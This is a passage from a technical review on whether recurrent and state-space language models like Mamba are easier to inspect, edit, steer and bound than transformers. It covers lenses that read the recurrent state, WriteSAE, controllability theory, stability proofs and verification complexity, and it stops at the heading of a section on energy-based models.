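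Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP by removing words from film reviews in order of their estimated relevance and measuring how the model's prediction changed. MambaLRP scored 1.98 on a scale where random rankings score about zero, while the better of two methods based on attention tables scored 1.19. Without its rule for the state-space part, MambaLRP scored only 0.58. Dropping either of its other two rules lowered the score much less. MambaLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

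Because MambaLRP holds the coefficients fixed, it gives a token no credit for making a layer forget earlier tokens, even if that was the token's main effect. Transformers have similar problems, since their attention weights also depend on the text and can misrepresent which tokens influenced the answer. Careful work on transformers also requires more than reading raw attention maps, and LaTIM adapts methods that researchers developed because those maps were not reliable enough. Adapting these tools to Mamba takes extra work, but researchers have already done much of it.

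### Why the results are so close

Steering slightly favours the transformer, probing slightly favours Mamba, and fact editing and feature matching show little difference. Similar results are expected because most of these tools read or change the residual stream, which works the same way in both designs. The tools were developed for transformers first, which could hide a small advantage for Mamba, but a large one would probably have appeared in at least one of the matched comparisons. Evidence that explicit state makes a model much easier to inspect would have to come from tools designed to read the state itself.

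## Reading the recurrent state of a language model directly

Wang and Reid (2026) built a lens that translates Mamba's state into words. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same shape as a single update to the state. The lens is relevant to variable transparency because it shows what a snapshot of the state contains. WriteSAE is also relevant to algorithmic transparency because Young used it to predict how one update changes the model's next word.

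### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens often fails in early layers because it assumes that every layer uses the same format as the last one. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a correction called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The result is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives in which each entry gives the change in one final number per unit of change in one earlier number. They averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

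J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(l,t)

where t is the position of the change and t' is any position from t onwards. To read a vector h_l, the lens multiplies it by J_l and then applies W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores:

scores = W_U norm(J_l h_l)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Setting J_l to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

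If raising one number in the residual stream by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, the derivatives are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. If that number is 4 in a new prompt, it adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the lens's score for "spider" (before rescaling). A word therefore ranks high when the activity would tend to make the model output it at some point, even if the model never outputs it in this text.

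This makes the lens useful for finding intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

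The lens can only label concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in early layers. Barez and colleagues estimate that it is most informative at about 38–92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the few lens directions active at any moment never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

Averaging adds a bias of its own. Suppose one direction raises a word's score by 5 in half of all texts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, while another raises the score by 1 in every text. The lens misses the first direction entirely, although that direction has a larger effect in any given text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove more generally that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay steady from token to token and are the same in different contexts.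 Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the lens as reading a small number of concepts that the model is likely to express soon. A concept that doesn't appear in the lens may still be in the model.

### Fitting the lens to Mamba's state

The Jacobian lens can also read a recurrent state, because a Jacobian can connect quantities of any shape. For Mamba-2, Wang and Reid wrote each block's state as one list of numbers and computed how each number affects the 2,560 numbers in the final residual stream. They fitted a state lens and a residual lens for 63 of the model's 64 blocks, using the same 1,000-prompt recipe. Both lenses produce results in the final layer's format, so their readings can be added.

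The state lens has two versions. A change to the state affects what the block reads out at the current token and, because the change persists, what it reads out later. The full-path lens counts both effects, and the readout-only lens counts only the first. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to parts of the state that fade slowly. If a part fades by 1% per token, a change of 1 has a summed effect of about 40 over 50 tokens, but if it halves with every token, the sum is only 2. This weighting could make the state look like a better long-term memory than it is. The readout-only lens doesn't have this bias, and it gave similar results in most of the reading tests.

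Neither version of the lens learns from examples of the concepts it is later used to find. A probe might succeed because it learned to compute the answer during training, but the lens consists only of the model's average derivatives.

### What the lens finds in the state

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on six kinds of task from the original study, each with a known intermediate concept that the model need not output. They recorded the concept's best rank in any block and converted it into a score. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one whose best rank is 10 scores 0.5, and one that never enters the top 100 scores 0. The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2 and for Pythia, a transformer of about the same size.

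| Task | Mamba-2, residual stream | Mamba-2, state | Mamba-2, both | Pythia, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.470 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.377 |

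The state scored higher than the residual stream on all six tasks, and combining the two helped on every task except association. Scrambling the order of the state's numbers before applying the lens reduced its scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the result depends on the position of each number. On poetry, though, the scrambled state still scored 0.049, about half the real state's score.

The gap for order of operations (0.795 for the state against 0.460 for the residual stream) is partly due to a weak baseline. The 0.460 comes from the Jacobian lens, which scored lowest of the three lenses on Mamba-2's residual stream for that task. The plain logit lens scored 0.647 and the tuned lens 0.666. Compared with the best residual lens for each task, the state still scores higher on all six, but its lead on order of operations shrinks from 0.335 to 0.129.

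Results for the other models were similar but less uniform. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual lens on five of six tasks in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3, and four in another. Adding the two readings together beat the residual lens on at least five tasks in every Mamba model. In Nemotron-3.5, the hybrid, it helped on four, but the researchers did not read the cache of that model's attention layers.

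These results indicate that at least some concepts keep the same place in the state from one text to another. Each block uses the same lens for every text and position, and that lens could hardly detect "Seattle" if its direction changed arbitrarily between texts. Mamba-3 needed an extra step because its coordinates rotate as tokens arrive, and the lens has to follow the rotation. The lens can't show how many other concepts lack a stable place.

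### Seattle and May

The prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ..." shows what reading the recurrent state can add. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but both lenses find "Seattle" in Mamba-2 at the end of the word "Needle". Over the words "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the residual lens's top 100 in every block, and it returns to first place only at the last token of the prompt. In the state of block 28, however, "Seattle" ranks first from "Needle" to the end.

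As the optimists predicted, an inspector who watched only the residual stream would have lost track of the city for several tokens. But the question strictly requires the state of Washington, not its largest city, so the example doesn't show that the model used "Seattle" to reach its answer.

A second prompt gave the opposite result. Mamba-2 had to give the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, and it correctly answered 5. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100. The state therefore doesn't contain everything the model represents, or at least not in a form this lens can read.

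Wang and Reid also measured memory with 80-word lists of countries, first names, surnames and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far appeared in the lens's top five in at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the count averaged 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron with the state lens, and 2.1 for Pythia with the residual lens.

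The count depends heavily on how many blocks the researchers read. In Mamba-2 it rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when they read 63 blocks instead of 23. The number of blocks can't explain the whole difference from Pythia, because Mamba-3 reached 5.9 with 23 blocks and Pythia has 32 layers. Some of the words may also be predictions of what comes next, since a model predicting another city may well assign high probability to one already on the list. The saved results contain only the counts, so nobody can check which words the lens found.

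A more serious problem with the Pythia comparison is that Wang and Reid didn't read Pythia's memory, which is its cache. They read only the residual stream at the current comma, where a transformer doesn't need to keep old words because attention can fetch them from the cache. The cache still has a separate entry for each of the 80 words. The experiment therefore shows that Mamba's state holds more readable old words than a transformer's residual stream does, not that Mamba's memory as a whole is easier to read. The same objection applies to the scores in the table. Wang and Reid also warn that their comparisons don't isolate architecture, because the models differ in training, size and ability too.

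### Editing what the lens finds

If the model uses the directions that the lens reads, changing them should change its behaviour. In the simplest test, the model has to name a member of some category, such as a country. Mamba-1 was about to answer "Canada", and the researchers tried to make it say "Brazil", which ranked 20th.

The original study swapped the amounts of the two concepts in the activity. This can backfire, because if the activity already contains more of "Brazil" than of "Canada", the swap reduces "Brazil". Wang and Reid therefore used a formula that always pushes towards the target:

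x_new = x + |x · a| (b - a)

where x is the activity, a is the direction for "Canada" and b the direction for "Brazil". Suppose x · a is -2. Without the absolute value, the edit would add 2a - 2b and push the model away from Brazil. With it, the edit adds 2b - 2a.

The table shows how often this edit brought the target into the model's top five candidates, and how often it produced the right answer to a two-step question. Each edit was applied at every token of the prompt and across the middle half of the network.

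| Model | Target in top five, state edited | Two-step answer, state edited | Two-step answer, state and residual stream edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 79% | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size to the state brought the target into the top five in less than 3% of trials, so the lens directions do affect the models' output. An older formula succeeded on Pythia in all 399 trials, so Pythia's lower success rate than Mamba's with this formula, 75%, doesn't show that transformers are harder to edit this way.

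The two-step questions were much harder. To pass, the model has to use the new concept, not just output its name. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, a question about the scientist's first name should produce "Isaac". When the researchers edited the state and the residual stream together, all four recurrent models output "Newton" instead. This kind of failure occurred in 37 of Mamba-2's 90 trials and 74 of Mamba-3's, but also in 72 of Pythia's. Mamba-3 sometimes did better when the researchers edited only its state. Changing elephant to snake this way produced the intended answer, "tongue", while editing both produced "snake".

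Most of these models are bad at two-step questions. Before any edit, the three Mamba models answered between 20 and 27 of the 90 correctly, and Pythia answered 19. An edit won't make a model answer the new question if it can't do so on its own. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got the intended answer in 47 of 90 trials on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer about ten times the size, though with a different formula. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence against explicit state, but nobody has yet shown, in a recurrent language model, that editing one concept in the state reliably changes the reasoning that depends on it.

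One result suggests that some answers may not depend much on the readable part of the state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in all 33 blocks in the middle half of the model. The model still gave all 37 answers it had got right before. It may keep the same information in the residual stream or in directions the lens doesn't cover. An auditor who reads a concept in the state therefore can't assume the model relies on it.

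### Replacing a single write

Young studied the updates that build up the state. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, each update b_t v_t k_tᵀ is a rank-1 matrix, so every row is a multiple of the same vector. The 256 numbers in the value and key determine all 16,384 entries of the matrix.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder for the residual stream produces vectors, which can't replace a matrix update to the recurrent state. One trained on the flattened state produces features with 16,384 free numbers each, and a single feature may mix many updates. WriteSAE restricts every feature, which Young calls an atom, to the form v wᵀ. An atom then has the same shape as one update, so a researcher can replace an update the model wrote with an atom.

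Young trained these autoencoders on 5,000 web texts, mainly for one head in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of the 2,048 atoms for that head, 316 remained in use. Some have recognisable triggers. One responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another to pieces of a name that the text has just introduced.

In the main test, Young compared three changes to the same step: replacing the model's own write with the strongest atom, deleting the write, and replacing it with a random atom. Young measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each change, which is zero if they are identical. The strongest atom changed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the strongest atom, 1.09 after deletion and 2.02 with a random atom.

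Deletion is a fairly weak baseline, though. Replacing a write with a typical atom still changed the model's top prediction in about 40% of cases, compared with 63–70% when the write was deleted. The atom captures part of what the write contributed, but treating it as a full description would often lead to a wrong prediction of the model's next word.

### Predicting the effect of a write

Because the update rule is linear, it's possible to work out what an extra write will do later. Suppose a researcher adds a small matrix ε v wᵀ to the state at step t₀ and leaves the text unchanged. The edited run and the normal run then receive the same writes from that point on, so these cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. The difference D follows

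D_s = g_s D_(s-1) (I - b_s k_s k_sᵀ)

where g_s is the gate, and the bracket erases whatever the matrix holds under the current key. If w is almost at right angles to the later keys, the bracket changes almost nothing and only the gates matter:

D_t ≈ ε G v wᵀ, with G = g_(t₀+1) × … × g_t

At step t the layer multiplies its state by the query q_t, so its output changes by ε G (w · q_t) v. Let u be the direction in the head's output that raises the score of a particular token. If the later layers pass this change on without altering its direction, then

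change in the token's score ≈ ε G (w · q_t) (v · u)

Of the three factors, G is how much of the write survives, w · q_t is how strongly the query at step t matches it, and v · u is how much the write raises the token's score.

With a gate of 0.98 at each of 20 steps, G is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If ε is 1, w · q_t is 0.5 and v · u is 3, the token's score rises by 0.67 × 0.5 × 3, or about 1.0, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. With a gate of 0.9, only 12% of the write would remain and the score would rise by 0.18. If the query were at right angles to w, the score would not change, although the write would still be in the state.

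Young reports a median R² of 0.98 for this formula, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. According to the appendix, Young fitted G numerically for each combination of prompt, atom and token, although Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters. The 0.98 therefore overstates how well someone could predict the effect in advance.

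In an experiment that comes closer to a real prediction, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should make a given token more likely, wrote it into the state at one position and compared the result with the forecast. The token's score moved the way the formula predicted in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the formula barely predicted the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of -0.06.

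That gave Young some control over the output. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal size, and let the model generate 20 tokens. Targets initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 of these continuations, compared with a third without the edit. Targets that started much lower never appeared, and doubling the size of the edit made the overall results worse. Paulo and colleagues had already steered a model through the state of a recurrent layer, though Young believes this work was the first to do so.

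### Where WriteSAE breaks down

The replacement test also worked on a small Mamba-2 model, where atoms did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions. The formula failed on Mamba-2, with an R² of -0.07, and the edits that had worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B had no effect there in 3,600 trials. Young attributes this to Mamba-2's different gate, which would need its own formula.

A bigger concern is that these results may not hold in larger models. In the one head that Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, a model five times as large, atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, and the formula failed as well (-0.05). The autoencoder rebuilt the larger model's state more accurately than the smaller one's, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. Young suggests that rebuilding the state and matching individual writes become different goals as models grow, and proposes training directly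 for matching writes. In a different layer of the larger model, strengthening atoms that respond to the ends of sentences reduced the number of line breaks by a third, but a similar attempt with proper nouns changed nothing.

DeltaNet, the version without a gate, shows that a close geometric match can be misleading. Its best atoms pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes, with a similarity of 0.997 out of 1, but atoms in that head beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Without a gate, there is no general decay of old writes, so the state at any moment reflects the whole history far more than the latest write.

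The atoms also change between training runs. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in the new set. Two auditors who trained their own versions would therefore describe the same state with different atoms, even if both sets passed the replacement test. Training with rank-1 atoms may also not be essential. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary autoencoder did just as well (91.36% against 91.25%) once Young reduced its features to rank 1 after training.

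### What the state adds, and how to compare it fairly

There is now a good case for reading the state when inspecting a Mamba model. Doing so improves variable transparency, since a snapshot of the state and the residual stream together reveals more than the residual stream alone. It's less clear that this gives Mamba an advantage over a transformer. A transformer computes each cache entry from the residual stream at that token, so a lens applied at "Needle" reads what the model uses to build the entry, and later tokens never overwrite the entry. The state lens may mostly recover for Mamba what someone inspecting a transformer could find by looking back at earlier tokens, though Mamba would still offer the convenience of a single place to look.

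The gain in algorithmic transparency is smaller. The update rule shows how a write fades and which queries retrieve it, and nothing in a transformer's cache fades in this way. But the rule doesn't show why the model wrote something or what the later layers do with it, and in practice those layers made the size of the effect unpredictable.

A fair test would again need a recurrent model and a transformer matched in size and training text, and about equally good at two-step questions. Researchers would fit the same kind of lens to the recurrent model's state and the transformer's cache, and allow the same number of readings from each. They would count how many facts from earlier text each lens recovers, including facts the model no longer needs. For the edits, they would use only questions that both models can answer before and after the change of concept, match the strength of the edits, and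 check that unrelated facts stay the same. Any advantage for the recurrent model would have to appear in the two-step answers as well as in the readings. It would also have to hold in larger models, since WriteSAE's main result did not hold when model size increased from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters.

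## Whether explicit dynamics make a model easier to steer or bound

Researchers can change what a recurrent model writes by editing its state, but they can't yet predict how large the change will be. For simple linear systems, engineers can calculate from the equations which states an input can produce and how long its effect will last. Arguments for bringing this precision to language models often confuse controllability, behavioural steering and guarantees, though a model can have any one of these without the others. In engineering, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it to any chosen state. Behavioural steering only makes a chosen behaviour more likely. A guarantee is a proof that some quantity stays within a limit for every allowed input.

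### Controllability and observability

Take a state of two numbers that changes by the rule

s_t = A s_(t-1) + B x_t, with A = diag(0.9, 0.5)

At each step, the first number in the state keeps 90% of its value and the second keeps 50%. The input x_t is a single number, and B sets how much of it each number in the state receives. With B = (1, 0), the second number receives nothing. If it starts at zero, it stays at zero, so no sequence of inputs can reach the state (0, 1).

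With B = (1, 1), both numbers receive the same input, but they forget it at different rates, which is enough to set them separately. Starting from zero, two inputs lead to

s_2 = (0.9 x_1 + x_2, 0.5 x_1 + x_2)

An input of -2.5 followed by one of 2.25 gives exactly (0, 1), and the equations have a solution for every other target too.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025) set out the general test in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*. A system with a state of N numbers is controllable if the N vectors B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(N-1)B are linearly independent. In the example, these are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which are independent. With B = (1, 0), they would be (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), which lie on one line, so the system would fail the test. A system that passes may still need large inputs. With B = (1, 1) and decay factors of 0.9 and 0.89, reaching (0, 1) in two steps would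 take inputs of -100 and 90.

Observability is the counterpart to controllability. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its state. Suppose the state is two numbers, and each step multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. If the output is their sum, and it reads 3 and then 1.9 with no new input, the state must have been (1, 2), because 1 + 2 = 3 and 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. If the output were only the first number, nobody could recover the second from it. An inspector who can print the whole state doesn't need to recover it, but observability still helps identify parts of the state that can't affect the output, which the inspector can ignore.

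*GHOST* (2026) uses controllability and observability to prune Mamba-2. It approximates the controllability of each state channel by how much the channel varies on real text, and its observability by how strongly it affects the layer's current output. It then combines the two measures into a score and uses that score to choose which channels to remove.

### Half-lives

For an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, the half-life in steps is

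half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ

An input fades to half its size after 1 step with a decay factor of 0.5, about 7 steps with 0.9, about 69 with 0.99 and about 693 with 0.999. In the two-number example, roughly half of an input remains in the first number after 7 steps, and less than 1% remains in the second. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes using the size of a layer's eigenvalues as a warning signal for memory failure.

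In Mamba, the decay factor depends on the text. A component of the state could keep half its original content after 69 tokens with a factor of 0.99, then drop to 2.5% after a single token with a factor of 0.05.

### Why the theory weakens in language models

The controllability test assumes constant coefficients and can give the wrong answer when they vary. All the numbers in a Mamba-2 head's state share one decay factor. If B were also constant, the columns B, AB and A²B would lie on one line, and under the test an input channel could move its part of the state in only one direction. In the real model, each token has its own B_t, which points in a new direction, so the channel can move the state in more than one direction. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues* (Gracyk, 2025) derives a condition for Mamba's observability, but it concerns the state-space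 equations, and a language model joins many such layers with nonlinear steps.

Steering is also harder because a user can only choose tokens, not a numerical input such as -2.5. Once earlier layers have processed a token, it sets the decay and the direction and size of the write all at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts lead only to separate points in the space of states, so there may be no prompt that produces the state an engineer wants.

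Even an engineer who could put a model into any state wouldn't know which one to choose, because nobody knows which states make a model honest. Controllability also isn't always desirable. An attacker who writes part of the prompt supplies inputs too, so a developer might prefer that inputs couldn't reach some parts of the state.

*Sparse Mamba* (2024) puts Mamba's matrices in a standard form that makes the system controllable, or in another that makes it observable, and adds a stability constraint to Mamba-2. A review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), credits these changes with better language modelling, more efficient training and better interpretability. The interpretability claim is the weakest of the three, because a researcher can see from the standard form how the numbers depend on one another, but the form doesn't give any of them a meaning.

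Mabrok and Zafari instead try to measure control in existing models. Their Influence Score estimates how strongly what a token writes to a layer's state can affect that layer's output, summed over the token's own position and every later one. It uses the coefficients the model computed for that text. In three Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the last third of the layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. In the model with the best training data, content words scored 15–20% higher than function words.

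They also found that early tokens have more influence than late ones, but the formula alone could produce this, because an early token's score is summed over more later outputs. With a constant decay factor of 0.9 and every other coefficient equal to 1, the first token of a ten-token text scores about seven times as high as the last. The score also uses absolute values, so effects that would cancel in the model add up in the score. They measured how the score varies, but didn't test whether changing a high-scoring token alters the answer more than changing a low-scoring one.

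*GenCtrl* (2026) defines control by a model's inputs and outputs, without using its internal equations. It calls a model controllable over a set of outputs if, from every starting point, some sequence of inputs can produce each output in the set. It estimates controllability with a statistical bound on the error, and finds that current language models and image generators are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. This definition is closer to what users mean by control, and it applies equally to transformers.

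### Amplifying a bottleneck

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* tried to improve Mamba by finding and amplifying the activity that limits its performance. The researchers split the weights of Mamba-130M into many components and measured the entropy of their use in each of the model's 24 layers. Entropy peaked at layer 20, which they interpreted as a bottleneck. This interpretation isn't obvious, because high entropy normally means that use is spread out, but another test supports it. Removing layer 20 changed predictions far more (a KL divergence of 813) than removing layer 19 or 21 (1.0 each).

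To find activity in layer 20 that responds to Mamba's step size, the researchers selected subspaces (in effect, the layer's separate channels of activity) with high variance across texts. Of the layer's 768 subspaces, 668 qualified. They then set each of these to zero in turn. If next-token accuracy fell by more than 2%, they multiplied that subspace by 5 from then on, and if accuracy hardly changed, they multiplied it by 2. These two groups contained 435 and 155 subspaces, so the intervention amplifies 77% of the layer, which is hard to call a bottleneck.

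The researchers tuned the method once per model on general text and tested it on seven models and six benchmarks, including question answering, instruction following and long-context tasks. They report an average improvement of 8.27% over the same models without steering. On the long-context benchmark RULER, the average score rose from 72.6% to 78.3% for Mamba-130M, but only from 85.1% to 86.8% for Mamba-2.8B.

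The paper reports a gain of 17.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but its table of control experiments gives Mamba the same score, 72.5%, with and without steering. In that table, amplifying other layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, and amplifying random subspaces of layer 20 lowered it to 67%. The controls therefore show that amplifying the chosen target does less harm than amplifying others, but they don't show that it helps. The long-context tests were also short (1,000 tokens for RULER and 256 for LongBench v2, where Mamba-130M scored 100% before any steering).

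The researchers also retrained Mamba with seven changes meant to remove the bottleneck, and this version did better still on RULER (81.7%). But they didn't test the changes separately, so the gain doesn't confirm that the bottleneck was the cause.

GPT-2, the only transformer in the study, appears in the long-context results without steering, and tuning the strength of one of its layers might have improved it too. The method also amplifies activity that already helps the model predict text, whereas behavioural steering usually pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour.

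### A memory made of polynomials

An engineer who wants to set a model's state deliberately needs to know what its numbers mean. Goffinet and colleagues build models whose state numbers have known meanings. They start from HiPPO, a 2020 method that describes the recent past of a signal as a sum of simple curves, such as a constant, a straight line and a parabola. The state holds the amount of each curve. If a signal rose steadily from 0 to 4 over that period, two numbers would describe it, an average of 2 and a rise of 4. Changing the rise to -4 would make the state describe a signal that fell from 4 to 0.

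The state changes at the rate

ds/dt = A s + b f(t)

where f(t) is the signal, and A and b follow from the choice of curves and from how much weight the past should get. Training doesn't alter either of them, so this memory treats all inputs alike. Goffinet and colleagues therefore add five extensions, each of which makes one ability of modern recurrent models explicit.

Salience HiPPO multiplies the whole right-hand side by a positive number g(t), which a small network computes from the input. A high g makes time pass quickly for the memory, so the current input takes up more of the stored record. If filler has a g of 0.1 and useful tokens have a g of 1, ten filler tokens take up as much room as one useful token. Mamba's step sizes work in a similar way, but a Mamba layer has many of them, while Salience HiPPO has a single g(t) curve that shows how the model divides its memory.

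Associative Memory HiPPO stores values at addresses between 0 and 1. It writes a value by bending a stored curve to pass through that value at the chosen address, and reads it by looking up the curve's height there. The curve's shape also shows how much a write changes the values at nearby addresses. The other three extensions show how pairs of past inputs combine, keep many timescales in one state, and show how forecast length affects what the model retains.

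Goffinet and colleagues tested these two extensions on small synthetic tasks, with single-layer models of about 25,000 parameters.

| Model | Copying selected tokens | Recalling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Salience HiPPO | 100% | 27.1% |
| Associative Memory HiPPO | 65.7% | 100% |
| S4D (an earlier state-space model) | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Transformer | 22.1% | 33.9% |

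Each extension solves the task it was built for and does much worse on the other. The transformer's low scores are weak evidence about transformers in general, since Goffinet and colleagues found that the recall task requires particular design choices, such as greater depth. On Wikipedia text, predicted one character at a time, Mamba had a perplexity of 5.54 (lower is better), compared with 6.80 for plain HiPPO with a nonlinear output network, 7.52 for Salience HiPPO and 20.41 for Associative Memory HiPPO.

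The experiments mostly show which parts of the past a memory holds, and they don't show that editing that memory gives better control over the output. Knowing that a number in the memory stands for a trend may also help less with language than with sound or sensor data, because the trend of a sequence of word vectors has no obvious meaning.

### What the stability results guarantee

The most common guarantee for state-space models is stability. If every decay factor is at most 0.9 and every write is at most 1, the state cannot exceed 1 / (1 - 0.9) = 10, however long the text is. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) proves such a limit for a model whose coefficients depend on the input, as Mamba's do.

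Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that small disturbances inside a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer don't grow exponentially as the text goes on. The result applies to released models large enough to be useful, and they tested it on Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Because they were concerned about rounding, they ran the models with less precise numbers. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points, depending on the number format, compared with 0.13 or 0.41 for the transformer Pythia. After fine-tuning with less precise numbers, Mamba drifted less than comparable transformers.

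This is a useful engineering result, but the problem it rules out comes from recurrence, and Halloran and colleagues note that transformers don't have it. The result also limits a change's growth only along the text, not through the stack of layers. The activation-subspace study estimated the largest amplification at about 3,500 on average for Mamba-130M, against about 250 for GPT-2, although Mamba's figure varied enormously.

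Another theorem shows that such limits can be loose. According to *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026), a disturbance n steps ago affects a stable model's prediction error by at most a constant times n⁵ r^n, where r is a decay rate below 1. The effect must eventually vanish, but if r is 0.9, n⁵ r^n grows for the first 47 steps, to about 1.6 million, and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 265.

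Tighter guarantees exist for much smaller models. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) limit how much a change in the input can change the output of a whole network. The usual method multiplies the limits of the separate layers, so two layers with a limit of 3 get a combined limit of 9, even if the network never amplifies anything by more than 4. To avoid this overestimate, LipSSM passes information from each layer to the next. When they set a limit of 1 and searched for the worst case in networks of up to eight layers, they always found an amplification between 0.995 and 1. They trained a two-layer model with 50 parameters and constant coefficients to imitate a simple signal filter, and leave larger models to future work.

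Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, use a similar limit to steer robots. If a robot amplifies signals by a factor of at most 18.573 and its controller by a factor of less than 1/18.573, a signal comes back weaker after each trip round the loop, so the loop is stable. Their three-layer controller meets this condition whatever values training gives its parameters. In simulation, it guided four wheeled robots around obstacles and one another. The proof guarantees stability but not collision avoidance, which the robots achieved because training penalised collisions and near misses.

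The gap would be wider for language. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" moves the input a large distance, so a limit on how far the output can move relative to the input may permit almost any change in the answer.

### Proving that something can never happen

A developer might instead want to prove that no input leads to a particular output, as Am8ryllis hoped to do with a SAT solver. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a model output "accept", for example whether any text with a suspicious symbol gets past a filter.

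If the model's numbers have unlimited precision, no algorithm can answer the question for every model. A linear recurrence can keep two exact counters, which is enough to check the steps of a simple machine that can run any program, so the algorithm would also have to decide whether any given program ever stops. With an explicit limit on the length of the text, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With limited precision and texts of any length, the problem is at least as hard for models with Mamba's type of update.

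Alsmann and Lange point out that similar results hold for transformer encoders, which read a text but don't generate one. So explicit state gives no general advantage here. Individual models could still be easier than the worst case, since SAT solvers often handle large instances of NP-complete problems. But nobody has carried out such a proof for a recurrent language model of useful size.

### What a real advantage would be

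The matched comparison by Paulo and colleagues found no clear difference in how strongly steering works, so explicit dynamics would make steering easier only if they made its results more predictable. A researcher would need to calculate from the coefficients, before running the model, which write to make, how large it should be and what else it would change. Young's edits to Qwen3.5's state only partly meet this standard. Recurrent models would be easier to control in a way that matters to users if these predictions held on new prompts, and if steering a transformer to the same degree took more trial and error or did more damage to unrelated answers.

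A valuable guarantee would be about how the model responds to text, for example, a proof that an instruction more than 5,000 tokens back can't change the probability of any next token by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the model then couldn't use a helpful fact from that far back either, and in a hybrid model a single full-attention layer could still retrieve the instruction from the cache.

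## Energy-based models and what an energy score reveals

The stability results for state-space models limit how far a disturbance can spread. Some energy-based models have a different property: a score called the energy is guaranteed to fall as the model works towards its answer. The energy measures how badly a candidate answer fits its context. The model starts from a guess and changes it step by step to lower the energy.

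Suppose the answer is a single number y, and its energy is (y - 3)². The usual method, gradient descent, moves y against the slope:

y_new = y - α × slope

where α is the step size. Starting from y = 0 with α = 0.25, y moves to 1.5 and then to 2.25, and the energy falls from 9 to 2.25 to 0.56. With α = 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6 and the energy rises to 12.96. Following the slope therefore doesn't always lower the energy.

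### Hopfield's network

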